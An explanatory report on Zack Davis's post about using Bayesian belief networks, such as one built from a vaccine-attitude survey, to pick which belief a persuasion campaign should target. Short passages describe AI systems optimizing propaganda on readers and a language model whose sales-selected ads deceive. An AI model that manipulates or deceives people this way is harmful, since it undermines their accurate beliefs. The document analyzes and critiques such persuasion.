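# Zack M. Davis's "Optimized Propaganda with Bayesian Networks" (2020)

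## What did the vaccine study do, and what did Davis say about it?

"Optimized Propaganda with Bayesian Networks" is a short commentary by Zack M. Davis on a psychology paper about the beliefs behind decisions to vaccinate children. Davis posted it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and artificial intelligence, on June 29, 2020, according to GreaterWrong, another site for reading the forum. He is a programmer, and his projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, under the name zackmdavis, include a program for Bayesian networks, the statistical tool the paper uses. He has also commented on language models and attempts to interpret their inner workings on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

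In *Articulating lay theories through graphical models* (2018), Stanford University psychologists Powell, Weisman and Markman set out to map the beliefs that support or discourage vaccination. They hoped the map would help educators choose which belief to address. Both the paper and Davis's reaction to it depend on a few ideas from statistics.

### Bayesian networks, interventions and structure learning

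A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, that encodes which variables depend on which and how strongly. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a "parent" of the second. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, variables further upstream carry no more information about it. The probability of any full set of values is therefore a product with one factor per variable:

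P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a light comes on if either coin shows heads. The network has an arrow from each coin to the light and no arrow between the coins, so the formula becomes

P(coin 1, coin 2, light) = P(coin 1) × P(coin 2) × P(light | coin 1, coin 2)

To someone who cannot see the light, the first coin gives no information about the second. Seeing that the light is on rules out two tails, one of the four equally likely outcomes. The first coin shows heads in two of the remaining three, so its chance of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the light is known to be on, each coin also gives information about the other. If the second shows tails, the first must show heads, and if the second shows heads, the first coin's chance of heads is 1/2 again.

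An intervention means changing a variable from outside rather than observing its value. If someone turns the light on by wiring it to a battery, the first coin still has a 1/2 chance of showing heads. To calculate the result of an intervention, you delete the arrows that run into the altered variable and leave the rest of the network alone. Turning the first coin to heads by hand switches on the light, because the arrow runs from the coin to the light. Anyone who wants to change one thing by changing another therefore needs to know the directions of the arrows as well as the correlations.

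Structure learning is the use of an algorithm to infer from data which arrows a Bayesian network should have. Imagine a record of a thousand tosses in which somebody has relabeled the columns X, Y and Z, so that a reader cannot tell which column is the light. The four combinations of X and Y each turn up about 250 times, so X and Y are unrelated. But in the 750 or so rows where Z is "on", X and Y are never both "off". A chain running from X through Z to Y would normally produce the opposite pattern, with X and Y related overall and unrelated among rows that share a value of Z. So would the same chain reversed, or a graph in which Z feeds both of the others. Two arrows meeting at Z fit the record. (A graph with an additional arrow between X and Y could reproduce the same frequencies, which is one reason why the algorithms penalize arrows that add nothing to the fit.)

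Often the data don't show which way the arrows should point. Both chains and the graph with Z feeding the other two variables can produce exactly the same frequencies, and with only two variables there is no pattern that would reveal the direction. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* gives the example of a survey in which people who exercise less weigh more. The correlation is the same whether inactivity adds weight or weight discourages exercise. An arrow in a fitted network also doesn't have to stand for a cause, a point Davis took up in a later post, *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal*.

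### The survey

Powell and colleagues started from the problem that discredited research had persuaded many people that childhood vaccines, such as the one against measles, mumps and rubella, could cause autism. Vaccination rates fell in many communities, and US health authorities tracked 667 cases of measles in 2014. The error had proved hard to correct. In a 2015 experiment that Powell had run with Horne and two others, simply reassuring people that vaccines were safe did not improve their attitudes, but telling them about the dangers of the diseases did.

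They argued that other beliefs support the misconception. A parent who thinks an infant's immune system is easily overwhelmed has a reason to object to vaccinating a two-month-old against five or more diseases at once. Another who is convinced that drug companies have corrupted medical research has a reason to discount studies that find vaccines safe. Repeating the safety statistics doesn't address either of these beliefs.

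To find out which beliefs mattered, the researchers listed 13 from earlier studies, anti-vaccine websites and their own surveys of skeptics. They added a fourteenth variable for the outcome they cared about, the intention to vaccinate one's children. They measured each variable with a scale of four to six statements, at least one of which was worded in the opposite direction from the rest, and took one of the scales from earlier work. They had aimed for a score of at least .80 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of one scale, but the scores in the final survey ranged from .73 to .91.

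They recruited 1,200 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each $1.60 for about eight minutes. They excluded the 70 people who failed at least one of two attention checks (an item might instruct them to select "somewhat agree"), which left 1,130. Participants had to meet an age requirement and have a US account and a good record on earlier tasks, but they didn't have to have children, so the question about vaccinating their children may have been hypothetical for some of them.

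Respondents rated every statement from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (+3). After flipping the scores on the reversed items, the researchers averaged each person's answers within each scale, which gave 14 numbers per person.

### From answers to a belief graph

From these rows the researchers built what this report calls a belief graph: a Bayesian network whose variables are people's beliefs. They used a linear version, in which each belief's score is a weighted sum of its parents' scores plus random variation:

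belief = constant + (weight₁ × parent₁) + (weight₂ × parent₂) + … + noise

Before running any algorithm, they sorted the 14 variables into four tiers by how abstract each one was.

| Tier | Variables |
|---|---|
| Worldviews | naturalism (natural things are better than artificial ones); holistic balance (an aspect of attitudes toward alternative medicine) |
| Theories | parental protectiveness; parental expertise (parents usually know more about their children's health than medical experts); medical skepticism |
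| Claims | vaccine danger; toxic additives in vaccines; vaccine effectiveness; disease rarity; disease severity; three beliefs about the infant immune system (it is weak, it has limited capacity, vaccines strain it) |
| Intentions | intention to vaccinate |

Arrows could run between variables in the same tier or from a more general tier to a more specific one, but never from specific to general. For example, distrust of doctors could cause a belief that vaccines are dangerous, but not the reverse. The rule forbids 59 of the 182 possible arrows among the 14 variables. It also puts the intention to vaccinate at the end of every path by assumption.

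Powell and colleagues tried the algorithms with and without the rule and found that the rule made little difference to predictive accuracy. They took this as a promising sign that their theory did not conflict with the data. That is fair, but it is weak support, because if graphs that break the rule predict about as well, the survey gives little reason to prefer the ones that keep it.

The researchers built the graph from the answers of 904 respondents and held out the answers of the other 226 to test its predictions. Within the group of 904, they compared 14 variants of three algorithms. The simplest, hill climbing, keeps making whichever small change to the arrows most improves a score for fit, until no change helps. The other two first determine which pairs of beliefs may be linked, then climb within those limits. One of these, which the researchers invented, allows a link only if the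 probability that two beliefs remain related, after accounting for all the others, exceeds a chosen threshold.

To compare the variants, they split the 904 respondents into ten parts, built each graph on nine and tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been used for testing. They repeated the whole process ten times. Graphs with more arrows generally predicted a little better, but the best-fitting variant made the test answers only 1.19 times as probable as the worst-fitting one did.

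The researchers wanted a graph that could guide the design of real campaigns, and graphs with fewer arrows are easier to read. They admitted that they had no formal way to balance readability against accuracy. They looked at the graphs that the different algorithms produced from all 904 respondents and picked a slightly less accurate but more readable one, which their own method had produced with the threshold at .95.

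The algorithm could not determine the direction of three of the links it found between beliefs. The researchers drew those three arrows arbitrarily, assuming this would not meaningfully affect prediction. That is reasonable for predicting one answer from others, since graphs that differ only in such arrows can fit the data equally well. But the direction matters for predicting the effects of an intervention, as the example of the battery-powered light showed.

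### What the graph predicted

The researchers tested the fitted network on held-out data from 226 people. For each person, they gave the network 13 of the 14 scores, had it predict the missing one, and compared the prediction with the actual score. They repeated this for every variable. Across all variables, predicted and actual scores correlated at r = .825, which corresponds to 68.1% of the variance.

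That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The correlations for single variables ran from about .30 to about .90, and the 14 values printed with the paper's plots average only about .68. Squaring each value gives an average share of variance explained of a little under half. The pooled figure is probably higher because people tend to score high on some scales and low on others, so guessing each scale's average would produce a respectable correlation across all the scales combined. Accuracy was better for beliefs near the center of the graph, such as vaccine danger, than for outlying ones such as parental protectiveness. The network still predicted strangers' answers well on several scales, which it could not have done if the opinions were unrelated.

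Three beliefs were directly linked to the intention to vaccinate: how dangerous vaccines are, how effective they are, and how severe the childhood diseases are. The other ten could influence it only through other beliefs. Naturalism, for instance, was strongly linked to medical skepticism and to belief in parental expertise, and all three were linked to more specific beliefs that influenced the intention. Powell and colleagues thought this might explain why campaigns so often fail. A worldview linked to many other beliefs may also affect how a person interprets new evidence about vaccines.

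The researchers had hoped to promote vaccination by correcting the idea that an infant's immune system has a limited capacity, but in the survey that idea barely correlated with the intention to vaccinate (r = −.097). They also used the graph to explain this weak correlation. People who believed in limited capacity were more inclined to think that vaccines strain the immune system, which discourages vaccination, but also that childhood diseases have severe consequences for young children, which encourages it. In a linear network, the effect along a path is the product of the weights on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over all the paths, so a negative path and a positive one can nearly cancel. The researchers speculated that correcting the idea might therefore leave intentions unchanged, or strengthen some people's intentions and weaken others', depending on their other beliefs.

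They based their advice to campaigners on the three direct links. The 2015 experiment suggested that beliefs about vaccine danger are hard to change directly, so they focused on the other two links. They proposed combining information about how severe diseases like measles can be for infants and young children with an explanation of how and why vaccines protect against them. Telling people about the diseases had already worked in 2015, and the graph added a reason to pair this with information about vaccine effectiveness.

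The researchers in the 2018 study surveyed each person once. They did not show anyone such a message or otherwise try to change anyone's mind, and they wrote that the model's ultimate value would depend heavily on future studies that did intervene. They planned to simulate interventions on the graph, pick the most promising beliefs to target, run the experiments, and revise the graph wherever its predictions failed, reversing arrows if necessary.

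### Davis's commentary

Davis wrote about the paper two years after its publication and admired its method. The post praises it for replacing a rhetorical question (what is wrong with these parents?) with a statistical model of why they think as they do, and uses a small invented example to show how a health authority could use such a model to decide where to spend its money. Davis then objects that the calculation selects beliefs to spread without regard to whether they are true. A soft-drink company could use it just as well, which makes it, in Davis's phrase, a "symmetric weapon". Davis says explicitly that this is not a criticism of the research by Powell, Weisman and Markman, and points out that the same procedure can help an honest inquirer find the belief that matters most to a decision. Davis is worried about people who settle on the conclusion first and then compute what to tell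 others. The post then warns of a possible future in which AI systems write most text and run this procedure on their readers, so that even reading plain text from an untrusted source could be dangerous.

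## Is the method indifferent to truth, as Davis argued?

Davis makes his case with an example small enough to work by hand. A is a parent's belief that vaccines are safe, B is the parent's belief that measles is dangerous, and C is the parent's inclination to vaccinate against measles. The weights are invented:

C = 0.7A + 0.3B

A health authority can pay for only one of two campaigns. One would raise A (safety) by 0.1, which adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to C. The other would raise B (measles) by 0.3, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The authority should therefore talk about measles, even though safety has more than twice the weight, because beliefs about safety are much harder to shift.

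Davis then changes the labels. A is now the belief that Coca-Cola isn't unhealthy (which Davis treats as false), B is the belief that it tastes good, and C is the inclination to drink it. The arithmetic is the same, so the company should advertise the taste. But if the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the company does better by spreading the false belief, which adds 0.08 to C, while advertising the taste adds 0.06.

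If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the campaigns are equally good when 0.1w = 0.3(1 − w), so the advice changes at w = 0.75.

| Weights on A and B | Raise A by 0.1 | Raise B by 0.3 | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.09 | B |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.075 | either |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | A |

Davis is right that whether a belief is true does not affect the choice, which depends on how much each belief matters to the audience and how far the campaign can shift it.

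Suppose we add a rule to Davis's example that a campaign may only move beliefs toward the truth. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the company has to advertise the taste instead, which reduces the effect by 0.02, or a quarter. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the company loses nothing, since it was going to advertise the taste anyway. The vaccine campaign loses nothing with any weights, as long as parents really do underestimate both the safety of vaccines and the danger of measles. The rule doesn't change the graph, so the indifference to truth comes from the goal of raising C as far as possible. Somebody with a different goal could use the same graph without being indifferent to truth.

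The rule does require someone to find out separately what is true, because a survey of beliefs can't show that. It also needs a target for each belief, since a label of "true" or "false" isn't enough. For example, a parent who already thinks measles kills half the children who catch it would move further from the truth if a campaign made the disease sound worse.

### True facts that mislead

The real Coca-Cola Company has used a technique that this rule would permit. The philosophers O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) describe in *Industrial Distraction* how it spent decades funding and publicizing research on the benefits of exercise, especially for weight. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a report on the company's influence. The worry was that sound research on exercise shifts the blame for obesity from soda to sedentary lifestyles. The Union did not accuse the company of fraud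 or even of funding bad research.

O'Connor and Freeborn model this with a Bayesian network that has two independent causes and one effect, like the one for the two coins and the light. A learner starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. After learning that obesity has risen, the learner becomes more confident of both, at 77% and 52%. The learner then finds out that inactivity definitely leads to obesity. Confidence about sugary drinks falls to 63%, because the rise now has another explanation.

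These figures fit a network in which obesity has a 0.1 chance of rising if neither cause operates, 0.8 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Once the learner is sure about inactivity, the probability that sugary drinks are also a cause is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 / 0.86 ≈ 0.63

The learner has made no mistake in reasoning, and everything the company said was true. If both causes are real, we can score the learner's error by squaring the distance between each belief and certainty and adding the two results. The total falls from about 0.28 to about 0.14, so the learner is better informed overall but worse informed about the one question that matters for regulating soda. A rule that required total accuracy to improve would therefore allow this campaign. To block it, the rule would have to give extra weight to the beliefs on which the decision depends.

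O'Connor and Freeborn consider the objection that accurate information can't do this kind of harm. They reply that the company selects which accurate information people see, so people end up with too much about the distracting cause and too little about the industrial one. I think that's right, though their network has no variable for who chose the evidence. A reader who knew that Coca-Cola was paying for the publicity might wonder why it wanted to change the subject, and become more suspicious of soda.

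Another variety changes beliefs about a policy's consequences. Suppose wind power has an 80% chance of reducing global warming, worth +1, and a 50% chance of harming birds, worth −1. Its expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If true reports about birds raise the probability of harming them to 90%, the expected value drops to −0.1 and the policy looks like a mistake, even though nobody has disputed its benefits. The rule would do better against a third variety, in which an industry promotes something that supposedly prevents the harm its product does, such as cigarette filters. O'Connor and Freeborn point out that this typically requires false claims, since an industry whose product had become harmless would need no propaganda.

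Their proposals include requiring companies to provide context, so that Coca-Cola could publicize research on inactivity only together with research linking soda to diabetes. Such a requirement applies to the whole selection of facts, which is the source of the problem.

### Who gains from a symmetric weapon?

The term "symmetric weapon" comes from Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). Alexander was answering a journalist who hoped that engaging stories and documentaries would help the public accept scientific facts. He replied that a health institute can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. The side with the better filmmakers wins, whether or not it is right. By contrast, he called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, he argued, the side that is right can produce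 stronger evidence. He admitted that debate is slow, works only on people willing to listen, and depends on conditions that may never fully occur.

By this standard, using a belief graph to choose a topic is symmetric, but the campaign's message about that topic doesn't have to be. For example, a skeptical parent can check an explanation of how vaccines work against the evidence.

One objection to Davis is that true claims may be easier to instill than false ones. The achievable change in belief would then depend on truth, even though truth isn't a term in the calculation. In the Coca-Cola example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the company does better to advertise the false claim because it can raise belief in it by 0.1. If people's resistance to falsehood reduced that to less than 0.075, the company would do better to advertise the taste, since 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, which is the gain from advertising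 the taste. A moderate advantage for true claims would therefore change the decision. Davis's algebra can't show whether they have such an advantage, which would have to be tested in experiments on persuasion.

But even a real advantage wouldn't make the method safe. A persuader who is willing to lie can use any true claim an honest one can, plus any false one. The dishonest persuader's best option is therefore never worse in the short run, unless the lie is discovered. Honest persuaders can hope that the facts mostly favor their conclusion, which would give them plenty of true claims to choose from.

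One reader of Davis's post asked whether the technique should be spread as widely as possible, on the theory that people using it for truth would outcompete the rest, or kept among "champions of the truth". In the simple model, spreading it doesn't by itself favor truth. If one campaign raises C by 0.09 and an equally skilled opponent lowers it by 0.09, the effects cancel out. Truth gains only if it has some other advantage, such as claims that are easier to believe. Keeping the technique secret doesn't look feasible, because the software already existed and the vaccine survey cost only about $1,900 in payments to participants. Even if everyone had the technique, whoever had the most money would probably still have an advantage, because broadcasting a message to millions of people costs far more than working out what it should be about. Alexander advised using symmetric weapons when necessary,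 because opponents will, but not mistaking them for a long-term solution.

Another reader suggested that the technique might be symmetric in a single use but not over many, because people who use it to discourage vaccination will suffer more casualties on their own side, which would normally count against them over time. This is a good point, but it holds only if the harm reaches the people who hold or spread the false belief and they recognize the cause. Where most children are vaccinated, a family that refuses may never see a case of measles, and when an outbreak comes, some of the harm falls on other people's children. Soda is an even harder case. Obesity develops slowly and has several causes, so an advertiser has years to blame a different one, and can avoid the harm personally by not drinking soda.

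### Cruxes and the bottom line

Davis also describes an honest use of the same calculation. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind about the question in dispute. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people who disagree to look for a crux they share. In its example, two people argue about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is nonsense. If each would switch sides on uniforms after being proved wrong about the clothes, they have found a "double crux" and can look for evidence about it.

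Davis claims that finding a crux is the same process as finding which belief a marketer should change. He credits the idea to Anna Salamon, whom CFAR lists among the people experimenting with the technique. The difference between seeking a crux and marketing is whether you investigate first and then decide, or decide first and then look for whatever will persuade others.

This is mostly right, but Davis's own numbers show a second difference. Take a parent with A = 0.4 and B = 0.6, so that C is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, who will vaccinate if C reaches 0.6. Complete certainty that vaccines are safe would raise C to 0.88, while complete certainty that measles is dangerous would raise it only to 0.58. Only safety is therefore a crux for this parent, and an honest inquirer should look into it. The health authority, with its limited budget, would still choose the measles campaign, because that raises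 C to 0.55 and the safety campaign raises it only to 0.53. Both use the same weights, but the inquirer considers how much C would change if a question were settled, while the campaigner considers how much a given budget can change C. This may lead the campaigner away from the question the parent most needs answered.

Consent matters too. CFAR says that in ordinary arguments, people guess at the structure of an opponent's beliefs, attack whatever looks important, and hide the structure of their own. It asks both sides to reveal their reasons, and warns that people notice when someone fakes good faith to get them to open up. A persuader with a belief graph built from strangers' survey answers doesn't need either side to reveal anything.

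The phrase "bottom line" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007). In its example, one of two boxes at an auction contains a diamond, and various imperfect signs suggest which box it is. The owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and fills the space above with only the signs that favor box B. A curious inquirer lists every sign for both boxes before writing down an 85% probability that box B contains the diamond. The two pages may look much alike, but the inquirer's conclusion would have been different if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's depends only on who paid more.

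A campaign with a fixed message can still be honest. A health authority may have studied vaccine safety with an open mind, reached a conclusion, and only then computed how to persuade people. Its leaflet adds no evidence beyond the facts it reports, but the earlier inquiry does if the authority would have said the opposite had the research come out the other way. Readers usually can't observe directly whether it would have. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter suggested checking a source's record of accuracy, whether it has an incentive to be biased, and a sample of the evidence to see what it left out. Yudkowsky intended the parable mainly as a caution about one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss unwelcome conclusions, since even a hired arguer may say something true.

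### Deception without a liar

An advertiser who deliberately spreads a falsehood is lying, but it is less obvious what to call an algorithm that selects a false message because it sells, when nobody involved has decided to deceive anyone. Davis discussed this problem in two later essays, both of which link to "Optimized Propaganda."

In the first, from July 2020, he proposed the term "algorithmic intent" for behavior that we can predict better from a goal than from the details of the mechanism. Some fireflies attract prey by imitating the mating signals of other species. Davis calls this deception, although fireflies can't plan it in words. He also imagines a lawsuit over an advertisement for a product that supposedly disinfects wolf bites but actually causes cancer. The company had a language model generate many versions and kept the one that increased sales the most. Davis thinks the company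 shouldn't escape a fraud charge by pleading that no human consciously intended to deceive.

A commenter objected that stretching the word "intent" this far could bring in misleading associations, since one might then say that people have pale skin because they intend to absorb more vitamin D. Another commenter replied that the term applies only where assuming a goal makes behavior much easier to predict. Davis conceded that accusations of unconscious bad intent could poison a community, but thought this was no reason to describe the behavior less accurately.

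The Coca-Cola example is hard to fit to Davis's definition of algorithmic deception, which is sending signals selected for making people's beliefs less accurate. The company selects signals for sales, and the false belief is a means to that end that works when the weight on it exceeds 0.75. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), the second essay, deals with such mixed cases by treating deception as a matter of degree.

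Its example is a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects, which contain a valuable metal, from red cubes, which don't. An engineer writes the program that labels them. The factory pays its supplier $2 for each object labeled as the blue kind and $1 for each labeled as the red kind, and the engineer secretly owns a share of the supplier. Davis measures a set of labels by its expected squared error, the average squared distance between an object's real features and the features someone would guess from its label. The error is 1.38 for the natural categories and 4.12 for a distorted set that counts some other objects as blue eggs.

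If accuracy is the only goal, the natural categories are better. Davis then subtracts the supplier's revenue in cents from the error, so lower scores are better. The natural categories now score −142.62 and the distorted ones −151.57, so by this measure the engineer should distort the categories. These scores imply that the distortion earns about 11.7 cents more per object and adds 2.74 to the error. The honest labels are therefore better if the engineer values a cent of revenue at less than about 0.23 units of error. If only revenue counts, the best program calls everything a blue egg. Davis regards the programs between the accuracy-only and revenue-only extremes as partly deceptive.

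The same reasoning makes the strict rule about moving beliefs toward the truth adjustable. Suppose the company subtracts a penalty for every unit by which it raises a false belief. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the health claim scores 0.08 − 0.1 × penalty and taste scores 0.06, so any penalty above 0.2 makes the company advertise taste. Somebody still has to choose the penalty, and a competitor who sets it at zero will sell a little more.

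The essay also describes how to recognize deception from the outside. Some harmless butterflies have evolved to look like poisonous ones. If the poisonous species changed its markings, natural selection would push the harmless one to follow, but not the reverse, which shows that the harmless species is the mimic. An outside observer could test an advertising program similarly by changing one thing at a time and watching whether the messages change with the evidence or with the audience. In Davis's example, the company switches from taste to the false health claim when the weight on health rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although nothing about the drink has changed.

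## Can a map of beliefs tell a persuader what will work?

The advertisers in Davis's example already know how much each belief matters to the customer and how far each campaign will shift it. Real persuaders have to find this out. They need a graph that predicts opinions accurately and has arrows pointing the right way, and a measure of how far a message can move each belief. The held-out test that Powell and colleagues ran in 2018 checked only how well their graph predicted opinions, and a graph can predict well even if some of its arrows are backward.

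### Two graphs that fit the same records

Davis shows how this can happen in his 2023 post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*. An invented family archive records whether it rained, whether the sprinkler was on, and whether the sidewalk was wet or slippery on each of 140,000 days. A textbook procedure adds these variables to a graph one at a time and draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If rain and the sprinkler come first, the graph sensibly has arrows from both to wetness and from wetness to slipperiness. If wetness comes first, the arrows run from wetness to rain and the sprinkler, as if wet sidewalks caused rain.

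Both graphs fit the archive exactly and give the same probability for anything that could be calculated from the records, including a 25% chance of rain. But their predictions differ if somebody keeps the sidewalk dry with a tarp. The chance of rain stays at 25% in the sensible graph but falls to about 3% in the backward one.

A commenter pointed out that the archive does slightly favor the sensible graph, because that graph needs only eight probabilities to reproduce the records and the backward one needs nine. Another commenter answered by relabeling "wet" as "camping", "sprinkler" as "swimming" and "rain" as "tired". With these labels, the graph that needs nine probabilities is more plausible, because camping leads to swimming and both make people tired. Someone replied that real records of camping trips would show different correlations, which would count against the simpler graph.

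Simplicity can't determine the direction of some arrows, because the graph needs just as many numbers with the arrow reversed, so Powell and colleagues had to set three arbitrarily. These arrows have weights of .28, .48 and .55, and the last is the third largest of the 26 in the graph, so a persuader can't ignore them. For example, distrust of medicine might lead parents to believe that they know best. In that case, convincing them that doctors usually know more will leave the distrust in place. If the belief causes the distrust instead, the same message will also reduce the distrust and change whatever depends on it.

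Even when data can in principle settle which way an arrow points, the difference in correlations may be tiny, as a commenter interested in social science pointed out. Suppose belief X is linked to Y, and Y to Z, and each link has a weight of 0.2, with every belief measured in its own standard deviations. If the arrows form a chain from X to Z, X and Z correlate at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both arrows point at Y, the correlation is zero. With 904 respondents, the typical sampling error of a correlation is about 0.03, nearly as large as the difference between the two cases.

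The sidewalk example also shows that the tier rule could be wrong even though it had little effect on fit. A rule that forbade arrows from rain to wetness would have been wrong without making the predictions any worse.

### Which beliefs come first?

One reader of Davis's post doubted the assumption behind the tiers, that general beliefs produce specific ones, and expected that at least some people form the specific belief first. For example, a parent whose baby runs a high fever after a vaccination might decide that vaccines are dangerous and only then lose confidence in doctors. For that parent, a campaign to restore trust in doctors would target an effect of the belief about vaccines.

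In *Willingness to Vaccinate Against SARS-CoV-2*, Bronstein, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2021) found a possible case of this. In April 2021 they surveyed 554 American adults who had not received a COVID-19 vaccine. They expected belief in conspiracy theories about the vaccines to make people less willing to get one. The tier rule forbids arrows out of the intention to vaccinate, but their structure-learning algorithm allowed them. It drew an arrow from intention to conspiracy belief and none in the other direction. People may adopt the theories to justify a decision they have already made, in which case debunking the theories wouldn't make them more willing to get vaccinated.

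The evidence for this direction is thin. When the researchers compared their model with one in which that arrow was reversed, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (z = 1.55, p = .061). They also cite experiments in which exposure to conspiracy theories weakened people's intention to vaccinate. They suggest that the influence may run both ways. A reluctant person, for example, might look for reasons not to vaccinate and become more reluctant after finding some. Their algorithm could not represent this loop because Bayesian networks cannot contain loops.

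Like the 2018 graph, the algorithm's results showed that beliefs about vaccine danger and disease severity directly affect intention, but they showed no direct effect for beliefs about vaccine effectiveness. A survey can miss the effect of an important belief if nearly everyone agrees about it, and most participants scored within three points of each other on the effectiveness scale. Partly for this reason, Bronstein and colleagues suspected that they had missed a real effect.

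### When paths cancel

Powell and colleagues suspected that opposing paths might be hiding the influence of the belief that an infant's immune system has a limited capacity. To illustrate with invented coefficients, suppose this belief raises the belief that vaccines strain the immune system (0.5), which lowers intention (−0.4). It also raises the belief that childhood diseases are severe (0.3), which raises intention (0.5).

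Path through strain: 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20

Path through severity: 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15

Total: −0.05

Weakening the belief in limited capacity by one unit would raise intention by only 0.05, because parents who stopped worrying about vaccines would also worry less about measles. If a second message kept their fear of measles unchanged, the gain would be 0.20. So a belief that hardly correlates with a decision can still be a useful target alongside another.

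But suppose the link between capacity and severity runs the other way, and parents who think the diseases are severe conclude that an infant's immune system can't cope with much. With the same four numbers, the correlation between limited capacity and intention is still −0.05, because severity now affects both variables and this contributes the same +0.15. The other correlations don't change either, so we couldn't use a survey of these four variables to determine which graph is right.

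| Direction of the link | Correlation of limited capacity with intention | Gain from weakening the belief in limited capacity by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity → severity | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Severity → limited capacity | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Correcting the misconception is four times as effective in one graph as in the other. The tier rule doesn't determine which graph is correct, since both beliefs belong to the same tier. In the real graph, links to other beliefs might determine the direction of the link between these two, but only if those other links are strong enough to detect.

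### Differences between people and changes within one person

These surveys compare different people, but a persuader wants to know what happens when one person changes. The two relationships can even run in opposite directions. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, trust in doctors and the belief that vaccines are safe may go together because parents picked up both opinions from their families. If so, winning a skeptical parent's trust might do little to change that parent's opinion of vaccines.

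A single network can make accurate predictions about many people even if the structure of their arguments differs. A reader of Davis's post was surprised that one network explained so much of the variation among people, and took this as a sign that they share even that structure. But suppose beliefs about vaccine danger affect intention with a weight of 0.8 in half of all parents and have no effect in the other half. A linear graph fitted to everyone would show a weight of about 0.4, which is wrong for every parent. It might still be good enough to plan a mass campaign, where the average effect matters, but it would be a poor guide to a conversation with one parent.

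In a conversation, the persuader can ask the other person for their reasons. Another reader concluded from the post that people's reasons are worth listening to even when they make no sense, because they may have a structure that someone can exploit. Someone replied by asking how many people know the structure of their own beliefs, and how many of those would describe it truthfully.

A persuader can also measure what a particular person gets wrong. Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, tested individual feedback in an online sample of 882 people. It brought people's sense of risk closer to the facts (d = 0.35, where d is the difference in averages in standard deviations) and increased their intention to get vaccinated. A widely used message from a national health organization had no such effect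 on perceived risk (d = −0.03). The changes in belief were still there two months later. Such feedback depends on the person's own mistake and doesn't require a graph of how other people's beliefs fit together.

### What happened when researchers tried to change beliefs

The 2018 advice to talk about disease came from an earlier experiment. Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, measured people's attitudes to vaccines and gave them something to read the next day. One group read a mother's account of her child's measles, saw photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella, and read short warnings about the importance of vaccination. A second group read a summary of research showing that vaccines don't cause autism, and a control group read about an unrelated scientific topic. The final sample was 315 people.

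The material on disease improved attitudes more than the control text did (d = 0.41), and the effect was largest in the most skeptical third of participants (d = 0.79). Here d counts standard deviations of the change in people's scores. Those changes were usually small, so the average advantage over the control group was probably between 0.06 and 0.29 points on a six-point scale. The researchers measured the advantage right after the reading, so they could not tell how long it would last. An earlier pilot had found similar effects among the more skeptical participants.

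The autism correction had almost no effect on attitudes (d = 0.05). Belief in the autism link correlated at −.70 with favorable attitudes to vaccines, so anyone choosing a target by correlation would have picked that belief. The belief may be mostly a symptom of disliking vaccines, or it may be a real cause that the correction didn't weaken enough, since it weakened the belief only slightly. If the belief fell by a tenth of a standard deviation and the whole correlation were causal, attitudes would improve by about 0.07 points, and the experiment could not rule out a gain of up to 0.14.

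Horne and colleagues also calculate the benefit of vaccinating in a way that a linear graph can't represent, by multiplying the chance that the vaccine works, the chance of catching the disease, and the value of staying healthy. The 2018 graph instead adds the effects of severity and effectiveness. If multiplication is closer to the truth, parents who think a vaccine is useless have no more reason to use it after learning that measles is dangerous. This strengthens the case for pairing messages about severity and effectiveness, and it means the best belief to target in one parent depends on what that parent already believes about the other topic.

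Frightening material does not always work. Horne and colleagues adapted theirs from an earlier trial. None of the messages in that trial made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child, and pictures of sick children increased belief in a link between vaccines and autism. *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, a later study, looked for such backfire effects and found none. In that study, only the format that set each myth beside the facts reduced misconceptions.

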